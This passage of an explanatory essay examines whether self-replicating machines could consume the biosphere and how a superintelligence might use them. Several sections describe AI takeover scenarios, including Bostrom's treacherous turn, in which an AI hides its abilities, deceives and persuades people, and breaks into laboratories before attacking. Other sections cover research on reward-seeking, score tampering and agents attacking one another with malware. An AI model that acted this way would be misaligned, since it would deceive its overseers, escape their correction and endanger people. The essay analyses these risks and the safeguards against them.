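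But however many attempts it gets, evolution can only reach a design through a series of small steps, each of which has to work well enough to survive. As Adamala and colleagues explain, a cell could not become a mirror cell by reversing all its molecules at once, and a cell that reversed only some of them would be at a disadvantage or dead. So probably none of the 10³⁹ cells that have lived was a mirror bacterium descended from ordinary life, although mirror bacteria would work as well as ordinary ones in isolation. Diamond-like machinery might be out of reach for the same reason, since it would need dry, sealed workspaces that are no use to a cell until most of the machinery is there.

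Human engineers do not have this restriction, and they have made many things that evolution never did, such as jet engines and radios. Drexler's example of artificial plants relies on a similar comparison. Commercial solar panels turn more than 20 percent of sunlight into electricity, while most crops store around 1 percent of it. However, a panel takes about a year to collect the energy used to make it, while duckweed can double in about two days. A leaf is far less efficient, but it takes so little energy and material to build that it is a much better replicator. Machines quite often beat life at a single task, and this is poor evidence that a machine could beat life at reproducing.

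The argument from evolution has another weakness, because people could not have evolved here if a microbe had eaten the biosphere a billion years ago. Earth's history would therefore be free of such disasters even if they were common on other planets. This does not hide smaller disasters, and the geological record does contain the oxygen crisis and several mass extinctions, but none of these looks like a microbe nearly eating everything. To learn about complete disasters, we would have to look at other planets.

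### Why are there no alien machines here?

In *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980), the physicist Frank Tipler argued that an advanced civilization would explore the galaxy with self-replicating probes. Each probe would fly to a nearby star, build copies of itself from asteroids and send them on to further stars. Tipler estimated that even with fairly slow rockets, the probes would reach every star in the galaxy within 300 million years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so if anyone had ever launched such a probe, its descendants should have reached our solar system by now. None have been found, so Tipler concluded that we are the only intelligent beings in the galaxy.

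Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that such probes would be too dangerous to build, because nothing could guarantee that they would stop multiplying. Starting from one 100-tonne machine, the population would match the mass of all the stars in the Milky Way after about 120 doublings. Travel would greatly slow this growth, since even light takes around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, but that is still a short time in the galaxy's history. Sagan and Newman therefore thought that prudent civilizations would refuse to build such machines and would destroy any they found.

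Sagan and Newman's explanation for the missing machines requires every civilization to be prudent, or at least the prudent ones to catch every mistake. A single exception could fill the galaxy. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) describes a similar problem with theories in which all aliens choose to stay hidden, since these require the same motives and behavior across vast distances. Sagan and Newman's explanation is also an odd source of comfort, because it assumes that runaway replicators are possible and that everyone able to build them knows it.

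Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg made the silence harder to explain in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), which outlines how one civilization could reach other galaxies. Machines would take apart the planet Mercury, surround the Sun with solar collectors made from the material, and then launch replicating probes. Six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to every galaxy within their reach. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach more than 100 million galaxies, and at 99 percent they could reach about four billion. If the plan is workable, visitors could have come here from millions of other galaxies as well as from our own.

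The argument from the silent sky assumes that there were civilizations to send replicators. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) takes into account how little anyone knows about the origin of life and intelligence, and finds a substantial chance that humans are alone in the observable universe. If we are alone, the empty sky is no evidence either way about whether replicators can be built.

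Even if there have been many civilizations, the silent sky is mainly evidence about machines that can travel between stars. Gray goo as Drexler described it has no rockets and cannot plan, so it could destroy one civilization after another and we would still see no alien machines. A superintelligent replicator might well go on to other stars after destroying its makers. The absence of alien machines is therefore some evidence against the idea that intelligent replicators often escape and spread, but almost none against the danger of gray goo.

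### What a consumed planet would look like

Mindless replicators might still be visible on the planets they had consumed. Stevens and colleagues considered a planet where a quarter of the living matter on Earth had become machines about a thousandth of a millimeter across. Wind would carry some of them into the air as dust, making the atmosphere hard to see through, and the rest would lie in dunes. The dunes might brighten sharply just before the planet passed behind its star, because starlight would then be traveling in almost the same direction as the observer's line of sight, and the grains would hide their own shadows. The Moon brightens by about 40 percent near full moon for much the same reason.

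A large asteroid impact could also fill the air with dust, and a natural desert could brighten in the same way, so neither sign would prove much by itself. The signs would also fade as rain and rivers washed the machines into the sea, which Stevens and colleagues estimate would take several thousand years. Their figures imply a shorter time. At three billion tonnes a year, Freitas's 1.2 trillion tonnes of replicators would be gone in 400 years, though Stevens and colleagues meant a rate of that size as an upper limit.

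If the signs that a planet was consumed last 5,000 years, they cover a millionth of the history of a planet five billion years old. Astronomers would then have to examine about a million consumed planets to expect to find one whose dust is still visible. They cannot yet study the surface of even one Earth-sized planet around a star like the Sun, so the lack of sightings of planets covered in gray goo is no evidence that such planets are rare.

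### The places where nobody is left to look

The same problem of missing witnesses applies to alien machines. If replicators had consumed 99 percent of the habitable planets in the galaxy, all surviving observers would live on the other 1 percent and would find their own planet untouched. They would also find it untouched if replicators had consumed none. So we cannot tell from Earth's survival alone whether the galaxy is safe.

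Observers can also learn a little from how early or late they appeared. If disasters often sterilized planets, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed rather late compared with other rocky planets, and from this Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) calculated in *Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?* that cosmic disasters able to sterilize it probably happen less than once in a billion years. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) came to nearly the opposite view in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They think humans are surprisingly early, because small stars will shine for trillions of years, and that perhaps this is because expanding civilizations will soon leave no room for new ones. The two results differ largely because they compare the Earth with different sets of planets, and nobody knows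 whether planets around small stars can support intelligent life.

Astronomers can also look at other galaxies, where a disaster would not have killed the observers. Machines that used most of a galaxy's starlight would re-emit the energy as infrared heat. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) looked for this heat in about 100,000 galaxies in their survey, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, and found none that re-emitted more than 85 percent of its starlight this way. This is evidence that replicators rarely take over whole galaxies, or at least that they rarely use most of the starlight.

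The evidence is weaker for very fast replicators. Machines that left a galaxy 100 million light-years away at 99 percent of the speed of light would arrive only about a million years after the light from their departure, and few observers would live during that gap. At half the speed of light, the gap would be 100 million years, so slower expansion should be much easier to see.

These observations don't cover the danger Joy and Bostrom had in mind, which is a replicator built by people. The Earth's long survival suggests that natural disasters of this kind are uncommon, although the evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody would be here to observe the record if one had destroyed the Earth. But for almost all of that time, nobody on Earth could have built a replicator, so even a perfect record would not show what happens to a civilization once it can build one.

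## What superintelligence would add

Everything that has multiplied outdoors so far has done so without a plan, as would the machines in Freitas's calculations. A superintelligence might design a better replicator than people could, choose when and where to release it, and adapt when people fought back. It might also have its own reasons to release one. Superintelligence could therefore make a release more likely as well as more damaging.

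### Where the intelligence would be

A microscopic replicator is too small to hold a superintelligence. In a 1959 lecture on miniaturization, the physicist Richard Feynman allowed 100 atoms for each bit of stored information, a figure Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence. At that density, Freitas's replicator of 70 million atoms could store about 88 kilobytes, even if every atom were used for memory. Qwen3.5-122B, one of the AI models that copied itself between computers in Palisade's tests, takes up more than a million times as much space. Storing information as densely as DNA does would only about double the replicator's capacity.

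In the microscopic version of the scenario, the machines would therefore be mindless and the superintelligence would be somewhere else. The superintelligence would have to give them instructions in advance or send signals from larger equipment, which defenders could look for and attack. A robot the size of a person has room for much better computers, so a machine that is both intelligent and self-copying would probably be large.

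### Which limits would remain

Distance would matter much less if a superintelligence planned the attack. A replicator that escaped from one laboratory would need about a month to cross the world on the wind, but a superintelligence could spread replicators before the attack and have them multiply only once they were in place. One of Freitas's replicators for every square meter of the Earth's surface would be 5.1 × 10¹⁴ machines, weighing 0.9 grams in total. Making them would release about as much heat as it takes to bring a cup of water to the boil. Winds don't spread dust evenly and many machines would be lost, but a thousand times as many would still weigh less than a kilogram.

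A single replicator on an average square meter of land could, in principle, convert the living matter there in about 60 doublings, or 100 minutes at 100 seconds each. Waste heat would prevent conversion that fast, because even a superintelligence could not change how fast a planet at a given temperature radiates energy into space. A better design might release less heat per kilogram, which would shorten the conversion from weeks to days. But a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people would not need to convert the biosphere. People make up about 0.01 percent of the world's living matter by Bar-On and colleagues' figures, so replicators that attacked only people could finish long before the global heat limit mattered.

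Better design could partly overcome the scarcity of some elements. A good designer would avoid sulfur, which caused Freitas's largest slowdown. It is less clear that any designer could do without the metals that living cells use as catalysts. A superintelligence might find substitutes, if any exist.

Energy is a firmer limit, especially for hidden replicators. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* puts the power from natural radioactivity in rock at no more than 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic meter, while designs for nanomachines typically need at least 10⁵. One cubic meter of working replicators would therefore need the radioactive heat from nearly 400 cubic kilometers of rock. A population could lie dormant underground but could not do much there.

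| Limit | What a superintelligence might change | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | The heat released per kilogram, and how much the replicators need to consume | How fast the Earth radiates heat |
| Distance | When the travel happens | Travel takes time |
| Scarce elements | Which elements the design needs | How much of each element there is |
| Energy | The source, perhaps including fusion | Every copy needs energy |
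| Chemistry | Which reactions anyone knows about | Which reactions are possible |
| Detection | How early people notice, and how they interpret what they see | A very large population has visible effects |

Intelligence would probably help the machines most in overcoming countermeasures. A mindless population has one design, so a method that destroys it in one place should work elsewhere. A superintelligence could release several designs and hold others back, or disable the laboratories working on a defence. This advantage would shrink if the defenders had comparable AI.

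### Bostrom's argument in 2014

In 2002 Bostrom mostly treated replicators and superintelligence as separate dangers. He combined them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a superintelligence may use replicating machines as weapons or for construction.

His argument begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent system could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

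The other main premise is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different final goals make the same intermediate aims useful, including survival, keeping the goal unchanged, better technology and more resources. An AI whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi could always calculate more with more computers, which take matter and energy. It could use up the resources people need to live without hating them, and it would have a reason to stop them from switching it off.

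Replicators can gather resources with little effort from their builder, who has to make only the first one. Bostrom makes this point about space probes, arguing that even an AI that cared only about its home planet might send one out, because it could put the extra resources into defending the planet or planning how to use it.

Bostrom then sketches a takeover in which an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and its abilities rise quickly. It conceals this and behaves well while it earns or steals money, breaks into automated laboratories and persuades people to help. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it attacks. If the weapon replicates, the starting stock can be microscopic. Bostrom imagines replicators spreading worldwide at concentrations too low to detect, then, at a set time, building tiny factories on every square meter of the globe to produce nerve gas or mosquito-like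 robots. The problem with this scenario is that nobody knows how to build the machines. The quantities are not an obstacle, as the 0.9-gram stock shows.

In one variant of this scenario, the AI is so sure of winning that it ignores people and starts building. It covers the Earth with solar panels, reactors and computers "within days or weeks," and people die because nothing is left to live on. That speed requires molecular manufacturing. Factories like NASA's lunar design, starting from a single seed factory and doubling once a year, would need about 34 years to cover the land.

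Bostrom warned against taking the details seriously, since a superintelligence would probably think of something better. His general conclusion applies only to an AI with no rivals of similar ability and no effective safeguards. Modern training methods have also weakened one of his supporting claims, that the first superintelligence might well have a crude goal such as calculating pi because crude goals are easier to program. Developers today don't program in such a goal. They train models on enormous amounts of human writing and then on examples and scores, which leaves the models' goals uncertain but makes a pure pi-calculator unlikely.

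### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it, according to Hiscott's *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The book includes a story about how everyone might die, which its online notes, *Resources for Part II*, say is not a prediction.

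In their account, replicating machinery first lets the AI make things without human workers, and later turns the planet into whatever the AI wants. Another supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, lists the technologies involved, including artificial ribosomes and molecular machines. It cites Freitas on ecophagy for the idea that the machines would boil the oceans by using them for cooling.

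Boiling away the oceans would take nearly 4 × 10²⁷ joules, more than 30,000 times what gray goo replicators could get by burning every living thing on Earth. All the sunlight reaching the Earth would take almost 700 years to supply that much energy, so a machine civilization would need a source such as fusion. This part of the scenario describes industry on a planetary scale, long after people had lost control.

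Their best evidence that small replicators are possible is algae, which are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimeter wide that can double in less than a day. They argue that designers could do much better, because evolution is confined to small steps. For example, the nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the whole neck, loops around the aorta and comes back up, covering about fifteen feet. The route made sense in fish, which have no necks, but fixing it in giraffes would take several mutations at once. If five genes help only in combination and each occurs in a tenth of the population, just one animal in 100,000 has all five.

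Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that proteins keep their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. They think life evolved to use weak materials because small changes to such materials are more likely to produce something useful.

This explains well why living things are not as strong as steel, but it is weaker support for a diamond-like replicator, because strength isn't what a replicator needs most. Weak forces let a protein fold by itself and let a cell take it apart for reuse with little energy. A superintelligence that wanted something able to multiply outdoors might do better to modify a living cell than to build a diamond machine from scratch, and the objections to mechanosynthesis would not apply to that route. Yudkowsky and Soares leave both routes open. According to a review in Lawfare, they have not settled whether a hostile AI would succeed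 in overthrowing humanity.

### A world without human workers

An AI could attack people without using replicators, for example by starting a war or releasing a disease. But to keep operating afterwards, it would need people or machines to run the power stations, replace broken chips and repair the data center's roof.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls an AI self-sufficient if it and the machines it controls could do all of this and keep growing without human labor, mental or physical. Such an AI would need mines, chip plants, factories and robots to run them, and it could carry on even if every human died of a plague. In the terms used for replicators, it would have complete closure.

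Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025), of the RAND Corporation, reached a similar requirement in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by asking whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or gases that overheat the planet. They could neither show that it definitely could nor rule it out. People are hard to wipe out because there are so many of them in so many places. A disease that killed 99.99 percent would leave about 800,000 survivors. Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would need to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, be able to deceive or persuade people, and be able to keep running without human maintenance.

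The last requirement does not apply to an AI that doesn't care about surviving. An AI that does care would not need all the machinery on the first day. Solar panels and dams can run for years with little attention, and if a tenth of the AI's chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years. The AI would need to be confident of restarting a chip plant in that time, which would take a great many capable robots. It could use the remains of human industry, with abandoned warehouses and machine shops serving as something like von Neumann's stockroom. Robots supplied from them would not have to be free-living replicators, at least until the stock ran out.

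The harder molecular replicators are to make, therefore, the longer an AI would have to wait before it could attack people without losing help it still needed. If a superintelligence could make them quickly, it might need human help for only a few months. If they are impossible or take decades, it would need people to build and staff its industry for years, and the growing number of robots would be visible. An AI that understood this would have a strong reason to cooperate in the meantime, so its good behavior during those years would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

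### Experiments take time

A common objection is that nobody can invent a new kind of machine by thinking alone, because researchers have to build equipment, try things and wait for results. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would need experiments, but they don't expect these to slow it down much. They think that on existing hardware it could run at least 10,000 times as fast as a human mind.

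How much this helps depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the project takes

(1 − p) + p/s

of its original time. Suppose that people would need twenty years to develop a molecular assembler. If 90 percent of that is thinking, a 10,000-fold speedup cuts it to two years. If only half is thinking, the project still takes ten. Beyond that point, faster thought makes almost no difference.

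The formula assumes that the AI would run the same experiments as people. A better theorist would probably need fewer experiments and could run more of them at once. Molecular machines are also fast. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second, so an AI with a working set of molecular tools could test new ones quickly. Getting the first set would be slow with equipment like the frozen microscopes in Ottawa, which needed a new picture after every attempt.

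In one well-known scenario, which Bostrom retells from Yudkowsky, an AI skips that stage. It works out how proteins fold, orders DNA by email, and gets someone to mix the resulting proteins, through payment or deception. The proteins form a crude machine that follows instructions and builds better machines. AI has since made great progress on the first step. The developers of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins. This progress has not led to a general-purpose assembler, so protein folding was not the only hard part, although the scenario rather suggests it was. A superintelligence might still find the remaining steps much easier than people have.

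### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Another doubt is whether greater intelligence would bring much greater power. Bostrom thought that a small improvement on the brains of apes had given humans their enormous power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, replied that earlier, much larger increases in brain size had no such effect. Perhaps a superintelligence would be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, much cleverer but no more able to develop technology.

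*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, collected more objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so a single project could not suddenly improve all of them and overtake the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that progress might stall as problems became exponentially more complex, which could also explain why whales are not superintelligent.

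Hanson's picture has held up fairly well so far, since several companies have models of similar ability. Bengio has become much more worried. The news report *The Age When AI Develops AI* (Jeong 2026, in Korean) describes a September 2026 paper in which he, Geoffrey Hinton and 20 others warned of an intelligence explosion. Their co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. At Anthropic, AI wrote less than 10 percent of the code that developers approved in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research tasks that AI finished with only human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The 22 researchers think that within two years AI could do most research projects that now take people months.

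AI is already beyond most people's expectations in mathematics. In November 2026 researchers using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject. A few days later came a five-page counterexample, signed by Anthropic's Claude, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

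These achievements are evidence against a limit at the human level, but they come from a field where a computer can do nearly all the work and check the result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered at least 96 percent correctly on one try but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right repeatedly and on slight variations. Most mistakes involved vision. A robot factory with no human staff would need good vision and would repeat each operation many thousands of times.

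Advice from AI does not automatically give people the practical skill to carry out a procedure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) had 153 novices attempt a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the set. Newer models may do better, and a superintelligence might pick more skilled helpers.

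Today's models are superhuman in some important domains but fall well short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires superhuman performance in virtually all domains. Their remaining weaknesses are in the physical work that a self-sufficient machine economy would need most.

### Would it want to spread?

Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accepts that people could do little against a superintelligence that had decided to kill them, but objects that Bostrom gives no good reason to expect one to form that goal. Agar argues that the first AI agents will be clumsy and their bad intentions obvious. A system for studying cancer that somehow acquired the goal of causing cancer would start recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and its programmers would notice and correct it. By the time AI agents became skillful, people would have had years to educate them, and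 there would be many agents to keep one another in check.

AI agents arrived gradually and clumsily, as Agar expected, and developers have had many chances to correct them, but doing so is harder than he thought. He imagined programmers rewriting the offending lines of code. A modern model's behavior comes from billions of numbers, and nobody can yet fully explain how they produce it. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), who works on this problem at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly." Moral education has had some success, though. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero.

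Bostrom answers proposals like Agar's with what he calls the treacherous turn. A weak AI with bad goals would do best to behave well until nobody could stop it, so testing would catch only the ones not smart enough to pretend. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book, thought this was possible but saw no reason to consider it especially likely. In principle, he wrote, the laws of physics allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken. He argued that what matters is which goals AI systems will probably have, and that people will build and teach these systems rather than pick them at random from all possible minds. He also complained that Bostrom's claim about a "broad spectrum" of agents seeking resources could mean 90 percent of them or 1 percent.

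Goertzel suggested finding out by experimenting on systems less intelligent than people, and researchers now do this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. Training had apparently made the model give more weight to the score than to the wishes of the people the score was supposed to represent.

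This is evidence for one of Bostrom's premises, that training can produce goals nobody intended, but it isn't evidence that an AI would want to spread. An AI that wanted a high score on its current task would have little reason to fill a planet with machines. One that wanted high scores for as long as possible might have more reason to, since it could use more computers and power and would not want anyone to change the grader.

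Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, expects such an AI to change its own scoring rule instead of doing its task. In his example, an AI scores 100 − *n* for solving a sliding-block puzzle in *n* steps and −*n* otherwise, so a two-step solution earns 98. An AI clever enough to rewrite the rule could set its score to infinity however the blocks were arranged. It would then have nothing left to do and would become inert. Menezes concludes that protecting the rule from tampering makes a superintelligence more dangerous, because it keeps working for longer.

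His result depends on which rule the AI uses to judge the change. Rewriting the rule scores infinity under the new rule but −1 under the old one, because it wastes a step and leaves the puzzle unsolved. An AI that wanted the blocks in order would refuse to rewrite the rule, which is why Bostrom expects goals to be stable. An AI that only wanted a high score would rewrite it. Højmark and colleagues' finding makes this second kind more believable than it was in 2016, but even that AI might first make sure nobody could turn it off.

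Bostrom's old example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator resembles one that Menezes attributes to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Minsky's machine had the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis. The actual proof did not require converting the solar system. That is mildly encouraging, though today's models lack the power of Minsky's machine to take any resources it could use.

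Even if a superintelligence had good intentions, its owners might not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by the people who control a superintelligence as a separate risk, along with new weapons such as nanotechnology and drone swarms. Agar hopes that a well-educated AI would refuse to help such owners, but they would first have to educate it well.

### Copies that drift and compete

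A careful superintelligence might hesitate to copy itself, because the copies could change and become rivals. It would then face the same problem controlling them that people face controlling it. Bostrom thinks it could prevent such changes. Each new space probe could check its software several times before running it, and error-correcting codes could make an inherited mutation as unlikely as the designer wished.

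The arithmetic supports him. Freitas's replicators would number about 7 × 10³² by the time they had consumed the biosphere. If each copy started with one error on average, and each of twelve independent checks missed one error in a thousand, there would probably be no mutants. The checks would take up room in a very small machine, but larger ones could easily fit them.

However, accurate copying does not guarantee cooperation. Two identical AI systems have different goals if each aims for a high score for itself. In the Anthropic experiment in which agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another, all three agents were copies of Claude with conflicting tasks. To avoid such conflict, a superintelligence might keep the thinking in one place and send out only simple machines, which would make its replicators more like gray goo.

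If copying is less careful, selection can also make AIs spread, even if none of them wants resources at the start. Versions that happen to copy themselves more often will become more common. Menezes considers persistence the only lasting goal of anything that evolves, and therefore regards evolved superintelligences as the dangerous kind.

Selection's speed depends mainly on the time between generations. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a mutation with a 3 percent advantage, which takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. That figure matches a standard approximation,

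t ≈ 2 ln N / s,

where N is the size of the population and s is the advantage. (Their figure of 2,763 generations for a population of a million fits an advantage of 1 percent. At 3 percent the formula gives 921.) With a million copies and a 10 percent advantage, it takes about 276 generations. For software that copies itself every hour, that is less than twelve days. For robot factories that copy themselves once a year, it is almost three centuries. Fast gray goo would need only about 109 doublings to consume the biosphere, so it would probably run out of food before a mutation like this could take over.

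Today the selection mostly happens before any copying. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) describes how traits spread during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives scores. Its mathematical framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. A company may then run a huge number of copies of the finished model, and a trait that prevailed during training will be present in all of them.

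After training, people still decide which models to copy, and they generally choose useful ones. That would change if AI systems could obtain computers or build robots without permission. Goertzel argues that superintelligences willing to create successors very different from themselves would probably win a contest with other superintelligences, because they would have more designs to choose from. He doubts such a contest is likely. But if it happened, a superintelligence that refused to make risky copies could lose to one that made them freely, and most of the machines would then descend from the less careful one.

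## Whether a release could be prevented or stopped

Engineers who hoped to build molecular machines began writing safety rules for them long before anyone could build one. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler helped found, held a workshop on the subject in Monterey, California, and Drexler and Merkle took part. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version of the rules in June 2000, two months after Joy's essay. Joy had joined a discussion of the draft in May and suggested, among other things, that developers be required to carry insurance.

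The central rule of the Foresight Guidelines is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." Most of the technical advice is about building machines that meet this condition.

### Safeguards built into the machine

One safeguard is to make the replicator need something that does not exist in the natural environment. The Foresight Institute recommends deliberately making replicators depend on an artificial fuel or ingredient. Designers of robot factories regretted a similar dependence on imported "vitamin parts" such as microchips. A machine that escaped could then copy itself only until it used up the supply it carried. Biologists have shown that this approach can work in bacteria. In 2015 teams at Harvard and Yale altered *E. coli* to need an amino acid not found in nature, and in the best strains they tested more than a hundred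 billion cells and found none that could grow without it.

A machine's dependence on an artificial vitamin would not stop anyone who could make the vitamin or redesign the machine to work without it. A superintelligence would presumably be good at both, whether it had designed the machine or was itself a robot with the safeguard built in. How long this would take depends on the vitamin. A competent chemist can make an unusual amino acid in a flask, but making advanced microchips requires a chip plant, which even a superintelligence would have to build or capture.

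A second safeguard keeps the blueprint out of the replicator. In the design Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, a central computer stores the plans and sends instructions, one step at a time, to many simple constructors. The signal could be pressure waves in the surrounding fluid. In von Neumann's terms, the tape and the controller stay in the laboratory and only the constructor multiplies. A constructor that escaped would receive no signal and do nothing. The design would also appeal to manufacturers because the constructors would be smaller and quicker to switch to a different product.

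The broadcast architecture protects very well against accidents, but it would be nearly useless against a superintelligence that controlled the transmitter. A superintelligence that used microscopic machines would have to direct them remotely anyway, and the broadcast architecture would let it do so. Freitas and Merkle think a single source of control is probably safer than several, but this is true only while the right people are in charge of it.

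Encryption is meant to keep the machines from evolving. If a machine miscopies one digit of an unencrypted blueprint, its offspring may still work, slightly differently, and natural selection can act on the difference. The Guidelines recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error turns all of it into nonsense. Many common methods would not do this, because they encrypt data in short blocks, and an error would scramble only one or two of them.

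Another way to get the same result is to attach a 128-bit check code to each blueprint and have the machine reject any blueprint that doesn't match its code. About one random error in 3.4 × 10³⁸ would pass the check. Even if all 7 × 10³² replicators in Freitas's scenario had received damaged blueprints, the odds would be almost 500,000 to 1 against even one passing, as long as the checking machinery worked.

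Freeman Dyson, whose comments Freitas and Merkle quote, was most interested in encryption as a protection against hijacking. He wondered whether living cells had evolved a similar defense against viruses. But a machine that reads its own encrypted plans has to carry the key, so a skilled thief could take one apart and find it. A superintelligence could write a new blueprint instead. It would probably protect that blueprint from errors too, and this safeguard would make its replicators more reliable.

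Expiry dates would get rid of machines that people had lost or forgotten, but would do little by themselves against a fast replicator. A machine that copied itself every 100 seconds could go through 864 generations in a day, far more than it would need to consume the biosphere. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, suggests limiting the number of generations as well. Suppose the original machine is allowed twenty copyings, and each copying leaves both parent and offspring with one fewer than the parent had before. There could then never be more than 2²⁰ (1,048,576) machines, including the original, however long they ran.

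Human cells have a similar limit, because the ends of their chromosomes shorten with each division. Most cancers escape it by switching on an enzyme that rebuilds the ends. A replicator with a broken counter would likewise outgrow replicators with working counters, so the counter needs the same protection against copying errors as the rest of the blueprint. But a superintelligence could reset the counter or leave it out.

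Later versions of the Guidelines recommend several layers of protection, which greatly reduce the risk of accidents. If four safeguards each failed one time in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, all four would fail together one time in a trillion. But a designer could deliberately remove all four at once. Jacobstein (2006) acknowledged in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" can get around most controls of this kind. He thought stopping one might take constant monitoring and an artificial immune system.

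### A net for the whole atmosphere

People could fight a colony of large robots by cutting off its power or supply of parts, or by sending bulldozers. Microscopic machines would be much harder to find and remove. The usual proposal is an active shield, a standing defence against hostile replicators. Freitas worked one out for gray dust, his hypothetical floating, solar-powered replicators.

His defensive robots are about a thousandth of a millimeter across. Each carries a piece of net woven from fibers one nanometer thick, with holes 460 nanometers wide, small enough to catch the smallest gray dust machine he thought possible. The robots start above the dust and descend at 10 centimeters per second, so one sweep of the whole atmosphere would take about 24 hours. Covering the Earth would take 4.4 × 10²² robots with a total mass of about 88,000 tonnes, or 88 kilograms from each of a million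 launch sites. The robots cannot copy themselves, so someone would have to make all of them in advance.

The net would take a day to clear the air, but the dust needs only 3.5 hours to go from the first measurable dimming to blocking all the sunlight. A net launched at the first dimming would have cleared about a seventh of the air by the time the sunlight was blocked. Freitas expected the net to catch up once the dust began to shade itself.

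The machines that the net missed would be a bigger problem. With a replication time of 2,750 seconds and plenty of sunlight, they could multiply about 40 trillion-fold before the next daily sweep, so the population would shrink only if each sweep missed fewer than one machine in 40 trillion.

Catching every machine would be very hard. Freitas calculated that by the time the sky had dimmed by 1 percent, about 10¹⁶ of the machines would be inside insects, 10¹³ inside birds and around 10,000 in each person's lungs. He suggested quarantining or inspecting animals as they passed through the net. A single machine that got through could dim the sky again in less than two days.

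Freitas also mentioned a faster design, with 10,000 times as much mesh, that would filter all the air about every 15 minutes. The dust could grow by only about a third between passes, so catching 30% of the machines on each pass would be enough. But the mesh alone would weigh 44 million tonnes. An active shield against gray dust therefore looks possible for a society that already has excellent molecular factories, though 88,000 tonnes is probably far too little.

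### Attackers and defenders

Freitas claimed that defenders have three advantages while the attackers are still multiplying. They can build an overwhelming number of machines beforehand. They are also more efficient, because they only have to destroy the attackers, which must copy themselves while hiding or fighting. Finally, destroying a complicated machine takes less effort than building one, just as a small missile can sink a large ship.

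He also gave a condition for keeping the number of attackers from growing:

M_def ≥ (t_d / τ) M_att.

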